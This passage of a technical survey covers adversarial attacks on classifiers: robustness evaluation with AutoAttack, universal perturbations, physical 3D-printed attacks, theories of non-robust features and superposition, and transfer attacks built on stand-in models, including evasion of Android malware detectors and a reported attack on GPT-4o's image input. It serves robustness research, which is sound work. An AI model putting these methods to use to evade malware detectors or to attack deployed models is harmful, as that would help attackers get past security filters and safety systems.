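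- A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, and halves them and returns to the best point so far whenever progress stalls.
- The same search with a different loss, the gap between the true label's logit and its best rival's, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so enlarged logits can't hide the gradient.
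- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients.

Each attack fails badly on some models. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of four defended classifiers of small photographs when an attack can change each pixel value by up to about 8 levels out of 255. The first comes from Mądry and colleagues, and the others from teams led by Atzmon, Xiao and Pang.

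| Defence | Originally reported | PGD, usual loss | PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Atzmon | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Xiao | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Pang | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |

Testing the Pang model only with PGD and the usual loss would have made it look extremely robust. FAB found no adversarial examples for the Xiao model, leaving its accuracy at 79.3%, the same as on unaltered images. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, succeeded on most of the images the model had classified correctly. For 48 of 49 models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of them. For the remaining model, the difference was 0.03 points,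 and the original testers had restarted PGD 180 times.

AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Researchers sometimes shorten it to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB, uses 40 steps instead of 100 and tests a quarter of the images, which makes its accuracy figures about half a point too high.

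Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. A fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness specific to one defence, so a thorough evaluation also needs an adaptive attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review with a testing tool, describes reliable evaluation as still contested. It reports, for example, that testers overestimated the robustness of a family of defences that clean each image with a random process before classifying it. The testers had calculated the gradients through the cleaning step incorrectly and judged each image on a single random run.

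### One change for many inputs

All these methods compute a new change for every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) presents single patterns that alter a network's answer on most images. The algorithm starts with an empty pattern and goes through a collection of images one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that moves the image across the decision boundary, adds it to the pattern, and projects the sum back within the size limit. It keeps going through the collection until the pattern changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

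When computed from 10,000 images and limited to 10 brightness levels out of 255, the patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. These figures include images that the network had already misclassified, so they somewhat overstate the damage. On one network, a pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, changed over 30% of the new labels. A pattern computed on one network also changed more than half the labels on each of five others.

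Once an attacker has computed the pattern, they can disguise another image just by adding the pattern to it, without computing a gradient or accessing the model. Recognising a known pattern would not be much of a defence, because processing the images in a different order produced clearly different patterns that also worked.

### Printing, cameras and lighting

An attacker who uploads a file controls every pixel. When the attacker instead holds an object up to a camera, the angle, distance, light and camera noise all alter what reaches the classifier, so changes computed for one exact image often stop working.

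Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the variation in the calculation. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, maximises the average success over a range of conditions:

maximise the average over t of [log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, P is the probability the model gives the target label, and d is the visible difference between the altered image and the original under the same transformation. λ (lambda) sets how much that difference counts. At each step, the program draws a batch of random transformations, calculates the gradient through each, and moves the image in the average direction. A change that helps only from one angle contributes little to that average.

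For solid objects, the attacker changes the surface colouring, and the transformation includes rendering the object from a random viewpoint. Once the viewpoint and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of the colours at points on the surface, so the gradient is easy to calculate. Athalye and colleagues also allowed for the printer's colour errors. They 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, then photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled 82% of the turtle photographs "rifle" and 2% "turtle". It labelled 59% of the baseball photographs "espresso" and classified 10% correctly.

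Covering more conditions generally requires a larger change, so an object that fools a classifier from every side is harder to make inconspicuous than a file that only has to fool it once. The turtle experiment also tested a classifier on its own, and the attackers had its parameters. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tried published attacks on commercial driving systems. Some succeeded every time against one function of one system, but the overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that these systems commonly store signs they have already detected, so fooling the classifier briefly may not be enough.

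### Text, software and network traffic

With an image, the attacker can set each pixel to any brightness. Other inputs allow far less freedom. A word can't move 0.05 of the way towards another word, a modified program still has to work, and network traffic has to follow the protocol or the receiving machine will reject it. A classifier's features often summarize the input, such as by counting keywords. An attacker may be able to compute a list of features that would get past the classifier and still not know how to make a file that has them.

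Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of feature lists the feature space. A computed change in features is useful only if some edit to the real object produces it. They name four constraints on the edits:

- which edits the attacker is able to make, for instance only additions;
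- what the edited object must still do or mean;
- whether it would look genuine to a person who inspected it;
- whether it survives processing before the classifier, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

For software, the hardest requirement to check is that the altered program still behaves like the original, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. Researchers therefore run tests and compare the results. For text, they may replace words with others of similar meaning and ask people whether the result still reads naturally. For audio, a limit on the loudness of the added noise serves much the same purpose as a limit on pixel changes in an image.

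Edits also have side effects. The attachment filter from the earlier example adds 2 to the score for each script and subtracts 0.1 for each page. Based on the gradient alone, adding ten pages should lower the score by 1, but if the only available way to insert them also adds a script, the score rises by 1. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features. For software, an attacker usually can't predict them and has to make the edit and measure the result.

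The attacker therefore searches among permitted edits. One method uses the gradient to estimate how far each edit would move the score, then applies the most promising edits first. Another makes random edits, keeps the versions that score better and edits those again. Some text attacks combine the two, using gradients to find the most influential words and then trying replacements.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful edit can exist only if some change to the feature values, within the constraints, also succeeds. A defender who shows that no allowed combination of features fools the detector has therefore shown that no real file will, provided that the list of allowed combinations is complete. A combination that does fool the detector doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because there may be no working file with those features, unless the attacker can produce every allowed combination,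 as with the pixels of an image.

*Phantomware* (2026) points out that a detector may correctly flag every working variant of a given piece of malware, in which case no search will find one that evades it. For example, if the attachment filter counted only scripts and the attacker needed both scripts in the file, nothing the attacker added could lower the score.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested an attacker with full knowledge of a linear detector of Android malware, and of a version hardened against evasion. Every altered app that their tool built got past the detector it was meant for, but this result excludes apps on which the tool crashed. They designed the edits to preserve each app's original behaviour, but in practice they checked only that the app installed and started on a simulated phone. *DroidBreaker* (2026) argues that producing altered apps that both evade detection and still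 work remains an unsolved problem, partly because earlier studies tested the apps' functions incompletely. A reported evasion rate for malware may therefore include some files that no longer do any harm.

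## Why the weakness comes from the training data

The linear argument explains how many tiny changes add up to a large one, but not why training produces a classifier that responds so strongly to patterns people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these patterns exist in the data. They predict the label on new images as well as on the training set, so training only for accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using them.

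### Useful features and fragile ones

In this account, a feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every input:

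average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

In an invented example, a classifier tells cats (+1) from dogs (−1) using two measurements of each photograph. The shape measurement averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The texture measurement averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. Texture is therefore the better guide: if both measurements follow bell curves within each class, texture alone gives the right answer about 98% of the time and shape alone 84%. After scaling, the usefulness of texture is 0.89 and that of shape is 0.71. If an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.2, the usefulness of shape falls to 0.57 and that of texture to −0.89, which means texture now indicates the wrong class as strongly as it indicated the right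 one before.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed problems of this form mathematically. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for shape and 0.1 / 0.0025 = 40 for texture. A typical cat scores 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. If the attacker lowers both measurements by 0.2, the score becomes 0.8 + 40 × (−0.1) = −3.2, and the classifier labels the cat a dog. A change of 0.2 is small by the attacker's measure of distance but equals four standard deviations of the texture measurement. Ilyas and colleagues also proved, for a slightly simplified version of the problem, that training against an attacker makes the classifier treat each measurement as noisier than it is, which reduces the weight of precise but fragile measurements the most.

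### Filtering the training images

Ilyas and colleagues used a trained model to pick out the features in real photographs, since these don't come with a list of features. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They first used adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples computed against it during training, and assumed that the resulting robust model relied on robust features.

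For each training image, the researchers took another random image and altered it until it produced nearly the same response in the robust model's last internal layer as the training image did. They then gave the altered image the training image's label. Anything the robust model ignores should have stayed as it was in the random image, so it should no longer have predicted the label. As a control, the researchers made a second set of images in the same way using an ordinary model.

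The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of classifiers trained on each set and tested on the original test photographs.

| Training images | Training method | No attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Filtered through the robust model | Ordinary | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Filtered through an ordinary model | Ordinary | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

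Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%, so ordinary training doesn't always produce a fragile classifier. But filtering recovered only part of what adversarial training achieves. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255 per value, which can add up to an L2 change of about 1.7. Robust accuracy was 61.6% with adversarial training but only 2.0% with ordinary training on filtered images. They found that the filtered images still contain non-robust features, which would explain the gap.

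### Images whose labels look wrong

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues did the reverse and tried to leave only fragile patterns to learn from. They took each training photograph, computed a small change that made an ordinary model give a wrong label, and recorded that wrong label as the correct one. They chose the wrong label at random in one version, and in the other they used the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every frog "horse". To a person, the photographs looked unchanged and nearly all the labels looked wrong.

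A new model trained on these images was tested on unaltered photographs with their true labels. It classified 63.3% correctly after training on the random version and 43.7% after training on the shifted version, compared with 10% for guessing. On a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The shifted version provides stronger evidence. When shown an ordinary frog, a model that learned from visible shapes would answer "horse", while one that learned from the invisible changes would answer "frog", provided the same patterns also occur in real photographs of frogs. The new model gave the true label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the changes on a robust model instead, the result reversed, with 5.8% true labels and 65.5% shifted ones.

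The experiment shows that a standard attack adds patterns that also occur in unaltered images of the target class and help identify them. If the attack had exploited only accidental quirks of the original model, the new model would have learned a rule that fails on ordinary photographs. But the experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. It also can't show how heavily an ordinary model relies on such patterns, because the attack had strengthened them and made the visible shapes conflict with the true answer.

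In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper and its authors' replies. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. Visible features don't predict random labels, but an attack towards "cat" may make each image very slightly more catlike, and a model can learn from that trace. In the shifted version, the trace is far too weak to outweigh the visible dog in an image labelled "frog", so Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) pointed to that version in *Discussion and Author Responses* as the safeguard against this effect.

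Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new model might be copying the old one through the labels, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues agreed with that description but did not think it counted against their claim that the old model's features really predict the true classes. They argued that copying those features would not help on ordinary photographs unless the claim were true.

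*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the mislabelling experiment on five collections of medical images and finds that models can learn from non-robust features there too. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs that robust models classify better than standard models do. It attributes the standard models' errors to non-robust features, which suggests that these models rely on them in normal use.

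### What the data tells an attacker

If fragile patterns come from the data, two models trained on similar data will tend to learn the same ones, even if their builders share nothing else. This would explain why attacks computed on a stand-in model transfer to the target, and it means that an attacker who knows a filter's training data knows something about the filter. Ilyas and colleagues' argument also applies to separate samples from the same source, so the attacker doesn't need the same files.

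They tested this by training five network designs on the shifted-label images, which they had made by attacking a model called ResNet-50, and measuring how well each design then classified ordinary photographs. The designs that did better on this test were also easier to fool with adversarial examples computed on ResNet-50 when trained normally instead. Five designs are a small sample, and some other property could make a design both better at learning from these images and easier to fool. But we would expect this result if shared fragile patterns cause transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) similarly links transfer to shared training data and pretraining, and suggests shared non-robust cues as a possible reason.

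The training method may matter as well as the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares models that learn from labels with models trained in other ways, and argues that non-robust features are much less useful to the second group. If so, these features are shortcuts for a particular kind of training, and an attacker would have to imitate the training method too.

### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

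Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The usual attack follows the gradient towards the wrong label, so it may add real features of that class to the image. For example, an attack that makes a model label a dog as a plane may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran therefore required the altered image to fool the target model while ten other models, trained on the same data from different random starting points, still gave the true label.

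When the change to each pixel was limited, the standard attack fooled its target model 99.6% of the time, and a newly trained model gave the same wrong label 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's version fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but the new model gave the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time. He then repeated the shifted-label experiment. A model trained on the standard adversarial examples got 23.7% of ordinary photographs right, but one trained on his got only 2.5% right, well below chance, because it had learned to match the visible shapes to their shifted labels.

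He also showed that overfitting can make a classifier fragile even when the data contains no fragile patterns. Each of his images was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and a little noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule can separate the two kinds even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9. But when he trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted even the wrong labels, a shift of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data.

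Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing bugs won't remove those. They added that Nakkiran's examples supported the link between useful features and transfer, since the ones from which a new model learned nothing also failed to fool it. An attacker who has only a stand-in model therefore gains little from bugs, which are usually specific to one trained network. An attacker with the target model's parameters can use both bugs and useful features.

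Crawford and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples use features of the data and how often they are bugs. For each model they attacked, they trained four copies from different random starting points and compared the copies' average output before and after the attack. They counted an example as using features if the average changed as much as it does between real images of the two classes, and as a bug if it barely changed. Very small attack budgets produced many bugs, while larger ones produced mostly examples that used features. Adversarial training protected against bugs at small budgets, and attackers needed a much larger budget to succeed by changing the features.

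This measure rests on the assumption that whatever the copies share comes from the data, so it can't independently prove that shared features cause transfer. A separate check does support the distinction. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images, 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label, but 86% of those designed not to transfer went back to the true one. The researchers think most real cases lie between these two extremes.

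### More features than dimensions

A rival explanation is that the weakness comes from how a network stores what it has learned. Here "feature" means something the network represents internally, such as "has fur" or "is in French", rather than a pattern in the data. Each layer of a network holds a list of numbers, and the usual hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space those numbers define. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the network stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

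When features overlap, activating one slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where most features are absent. Suppose that "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. An attacker who raises each of the 50 by only 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to "dog", although nothing in the picture has become more doglike. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that very small networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition increased, but it draws no firm conclusion about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

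Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and suggested that superposition may be the main cause. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 internal units. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them and became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored. In one exception to the trend, networks became temporarily more robust when they stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of overlap.

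For a full-sized photograph classifier, the researchers could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody could adjust superposition directly. They measured it with a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's numbers from a few active features and should be less accurate when more features overlap. The autoencoder was more accurate on more robust classifiers. Attacks with many steps also nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage of the network, from 126 to 351. Both results fit the account, but the first depends on an indirect measure, and an attack could activate more features for some other reason.

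Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps to predict the attack. In a small linear network, the most effective change to each input value depends on how that value's direction aligns with the difference between the target class and the true class. The changes found by projected gradient descent matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0.

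They also connected the overlaps to the training data. A network tends to keep features apart if they often occur together, since that is when overlap causes errors. When the features in their artificial data occurred independently, networks with different random starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When a pattern of co-occurrence covered all the features and left essentially one good arrangement, 98% transferred. The superposition account therefore leads to much the same practical conclusion as that of Ilyas and colleagues, that an attacker who knows the data can predict a good deal about the model.

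### Where the accounts differ

Ilyas and colleagues argue that a feature's fragility depends on the data and on the changes an attacker is allowed to make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it also depends on how the network stores the feature. The same feature could be robust in a network that gives it a separate direction and fragile in one where it shares directions with other features, which is called superposition. If superposition were the main cause, a network with enough dimensions to store features separately should resist attack even when it learns from unfiltered data.

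Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial example in 1,000 attempts on small networks with as many internal dimensions as classes. But in their artificial task, every input value was real evidence for one class, so a network without overlap could change its answer only when the correct answer had changed too. The data contained no fragile shortcuts to learn, so the test couldn't have revealed the weakness that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

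Stevinson and colleagues' evidence from image classifiers is weaker. An attack that made a classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". Overlaps between classes predicted such side effects. When the researchers forced ten classes through two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten dimensions it was 0.16, although such networks are still vulnerable to attack. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes a similar divide between results for models whose features are known and indirect measurements in trained networks.

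The two accounts may describe parts of the same process. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks could learn something useful from the mislabelled images because the attack had activated combinations of features that are themselves useful, though they didn't test this. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features because they hurt performance under attack, which leaves fewer features sharing the same space. A decisive test would change the amount of superposition in a realistic image network without changing its training data.

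A third account attributes the weakness to the size of the regions that a network assigns to each class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) repeatedly started from random noise and altered it until a network confidently classified it as a cat. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in roughly 20. If the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, every photograph lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, as this account predicts, but the correlation doesn't show which causes the other. In a model that matches images with text, a string of gibberish had a region about as high-dimensional as that of "a photo of a bedroom". Patterns that identify a class in the training data don't easily explain this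 result.

Fragile patterns may not be the only reason attacks transfer between models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares which parts of an image different models are most sensitive to under attack. The similarity was close to zero between ordinary models but consistently positive between adversarially trained ones, and simple attacks transferred better between the adversarially trained models. A possible explanation, from *Defense That Attacks* (2025), is that adversarially trained models all learn to focus on the same meaningful parts of an object. Models can therefore share weaknesses in features that people would recognise, so removing the fragile patterns doesn't necessarily make two models fail independently.

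### Robust classifiers and human categories

Ilyas and colleagues called adversarial examples a human phenomenon, because some predictive features count as fragile only under people's idea of a small change. A classifier trained to ignore such features might therefore classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four of the most robust photograph classifiers available. They searched an image generator for pictures that two classifiers confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They collected 1,008 such pictures and had 60 people choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

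Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. The average had to be about 50%, because the two models always disagreed and people had to side with one of them. But a model that categorised pictures as people do would have matched their choices about 86% of the time, according to a simulation. People mostly agreed with each other, and the majority view of the other participants predicted an individual's choice at least 85% of the time.

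Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. On average, these classifiers agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% between two people, and agreement did not rise significantly with robustness. An earlier experiment had found that people usually side with a robust model against an ordinary one, so adversarial training seems to bring classifiers somewhat closer to human judgement. But it controls a classifier's answers only within a small distance of natural images, and the pictures in this test could lie farther away.

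## How an attack is built on a stand-in model

An attacker who doesn't have the target model can compute the adversarial example on a stand-in and rely on it transferring to the target. They first collect data like the target's and train a model on it, or download a model already trained on such data. They then run a white-box attack on this stand-in. They can test the result on other stand-ins that they didn't use to compute it, and start again if it fails on many of them. Finally, they submit it to the target, perhaps just once.

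An attacker with a single attempt has good reason to use the whole perturbation budget. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes it as widely accepted that an example transfers better if the stand-in misclassifies it with high confidence than if it barely crosses the decision boundary. Testing the example on other stand-ins gives a rough estimate of its chance of success, but the estimate will be too high if the stand-ins resemble one another more than they resemble the target.

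### How closely the stand-in must match

The earlier example, a weighted sum of 10,000 values in which every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, shows how good a stand-in has to be. The filter blocks scores above 0. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight can lower the score from 3 to −2 by changing each value by 0.05.

Suppose the attacker has only a stand-in, whose weights are the same size but have the right sign for a share a of the values. Each change based on a right sign lowers the score by 0.0005, and each change based on a wrong sign raises it by 0.0005. The total drop is

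10,000 × 0.0005 × (a − (1 − a)) = 5(2a − 1)

The drop has to exceed 3, so a has to exceed 0.8. A stand-in with 70% of the signs right lowers the score by only 2, so the filter still blocks the input. If the attacker may change each value by 0.1 instead, the drop doubles and a only has to exceed 0.65. A larger budget can therefore make up for a less accurate stand-in, but only if a is above 0.5.

The gradients of real networks also tend to agree in sign. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, compared the signs of stand-ins' gradients with those of a target's on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Random patterns of signs matched about half the time at every pixel. The stand-ins matched the target more often than that near the centre of the image, where the digit is, and the agreement grew as they trained one stand-in further. Stand-ins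 whose attacks transferred less well had fewer pixels where the signs frequently matched.

### What decides whether an attack transfers

Demontis and colleagues derived a more general version of the formula. If the loss is roughly linear near the input and the budget ε limits the Euclidean length of the change, then

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε × S × R

Here S is the length of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to small changes. R is the alignment, the cosine similarity between the stand-in's gradient and the target's. The weighted sum follows the same pattern, although its budget limits each value separately. In that example, 5 is the drop an attacker with the target's own weights would achieve, and 2a − 1 is the cosine.

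A third quantity, V, measures how much the stand-in's loss at a given input varies when the attacker trains it on a different sample of the same data. A complex model may have many small peaks in its loss that depend on which examples it was trained on. An attack that climbs one of these peaks will fail if the target has no peak there.

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the stand-ins on 5,900 others, and sent the targets no queries. For each learning method they trained a simple and a complex version, mainly by varying how heavily the training penalised large weights. The simple versions made better stand-ins on average, and they worked about as well when trained on a fifth of the images. They were also harder to fool as targets, so a model that is difficult to attack directly can be a good stand-in. But adversarial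 examples computed on the simple versions needed larger changes to the images.

The main results were the same for Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 of the detectors' 5,000 features to each malicious app. One difference was that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, resisted the malware attack much better. In the digit test, attacks computed on other kinds of model fooled them easily. One tree, for example, chose "8" if a certain feature exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that feature from 0 to 0.028. That attack altered almost every pixel, so it was likely to affect every tree, whereas the malware attack changed only a few features.

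These tests favored the attacker, who knew the features and had data from the same source as the target's. An attacker also can't measure R without the target's gradient. The theory still helps the attacker choose a stand-in, because they can measure V by training several versions of their own model.

### Avoiding overfitting to the stand-in

A white-box attack that works very well on the stand-in may transfer badly. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, computed adversarial examples on the photograph classifier Inception v3 and tried them on its successor, Inception v4. The one-step fast gradient sign method fooled v3 72.3% of the time and v4 28.2% of the time. A multi-step attack fooled v3 every time but v4 only 22.8% of the time. Dong and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data. The multi-step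 attack exploits details of v3's loss that v4 doesn't share.

Their remedy was momentum, which makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one:

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹)

Here g is a running total of the gradients, each rescaled so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1, and μ (mu) sets how much of the previous total carries over to each step. Suppose μ is 0.9 and one pixel's rescaled gradient, in convenient units, is 1, then 1, then −0.5. The totals are 1, 1.9 and 0.9 × 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.21, so the attack still brightens the pixel on the third step, whereas without momentum it would darken it. A brief reversal in the gradient may be peculiar to the stand-in, but a direction that persists over many steps is more likely to work against other models. Momentum raised the success rate on Inception v4 to 48.8%, and the method won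 both attack contests at a 2017 competition (*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018).

Another remedy is to alter the image at random before calculating each gradient, for instance by resizing, shifting or rotating parts of it, and often to average the gradients from several altered copies. This is meant to make the adversarial change depend less on how one stand-in responds to one exact arrangement of pixels, as *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) explains. Athalye and colleagues used the same idea to make objects that fool a classifier from many angles.

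The attacker can also use several stand-ins at once. In the weighted-sum example, suppose each stand-in has the right sign for 70% of the values and makes its mistakes independently of the others. If the attacker follows the majority of three stand-ins, the share of right signs rises to 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, which is just too low for the input to pass. With five stand-ins, the share is about 0.837, so the score falls by 3.4 and the input passes, although none of the five would have been good enough alone. Stand-ins that make the same mistakes help less. For neural networks, Dong and colleagues got the best results by averaging the models' logits rather than their probabilities or losses.

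Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred such attacks under the same rules. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 photographs that each of four targets misclassified when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The stand-in was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small local patterns. The targets were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another.

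| Attack | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 11.9 | 14.1 | 18.7 | 19.4 |
| Many steps | 7.5 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Many steps with momentum | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 27.5 | 39.7 | 49.5 | 45.3 |
| Momentum and four convolutional stand-ins | 32.2 | 52.6 | 67.5 | 65.3 |
| OPS, which combines many transformations with random noise | 90.6 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.3 |

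*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that OPS comes close to white-box success with a single stand-in, but that methods of its kind need much more computation than a single transformation. An adversarially trained target misclassified 60.9% of the images altered by OPS, and between 39.7% and 43.4% of those altered by the other attacks in the table. These figures include every wrong label, so the attacks may not have caused most of the errors. Wang and colleagues also found that several newly published methods did worse than older ones that their designers had not compared them with.

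Attacks succeed much less often when the attacker wants a specific wrong label. One method, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, made Swin misclassify 84.7% of the photographs but produced the chosen label for only 29.2%. For ViT the figures were 54.3% and 4.4%. A filter that outputs only "allow" or "block" lacks this protection, because each input has only one possible wrong label. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), most security classifiers are of this kind.

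Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, increased the number of stand-ins to 64. The rate at which targets gave a chosen wrong label rose roughly with the logarithm of that number, so going from 32 to 64 stand-ins added about as many percentage points as going from one to two. Simple averaging failed with large groups because the models' gradients pointed in such different directions that they cancelled out, so the team used a method that favours changes on which the gradients agree. With a group of image encoders as stand-ins, they reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4o, then a current commercial model. The main drawback is computing time, because the attacker has to calculate a gradient for every stand-in at every step, as *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) notes.

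### Targets built on a public network

A developer who starts from a public pretrained network often keeps its layers fixed and trains only a new last layer. The fixed layers, called the feature extractor, turn an image into a list of numbers, and the new layer, called the head, turns those numbers into an answer. An attacker who downloads the same network therefore has every part of the developer's model except the head.

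In *Headless Horseman*, Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) first tested how much the head matters. Their attack used a stand-in trained on the target's data but ignored its head. It changed each image to move the stand-in's internal numbers for that image away from the average for its true class. With pixel changes limited to 8 levels out of 255, this cut the target's accuracy to 10.6%, compared with 11.0% for an ordinary attack that used the stand-in's head.

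In the next experiment, the attacker knew the target's feature extractor but none of its classes, not even how many there were. The target sorted small photographs into ten classes. The attacker ran each photograph through the public network with its original head, which had learned quite different labels, and picked a label that this head ranked fairly high but not first. The attacker then changed the photograph to make that label more likely. The label didn't have to make sense for the photograph. Moving the extracted features far enough towards a different kind of object often changed the target's answer, even though the attacker had never seen the target's head.

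The target's error rate rose from 22.1% to 66.2%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.4%, so the target was already fragile and the attack accounts for only part of the increase. The attack worked better with labels that were already likely under the public head than with unlikely ones. Abdelkader and colleagues trained only the last layer. A developer who retrains the whole network changes the feature extractor too, so the attacker's copy becomes an ordinary stand-in, though probably still a closely related one.

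### Training a stand-in on the target's answers

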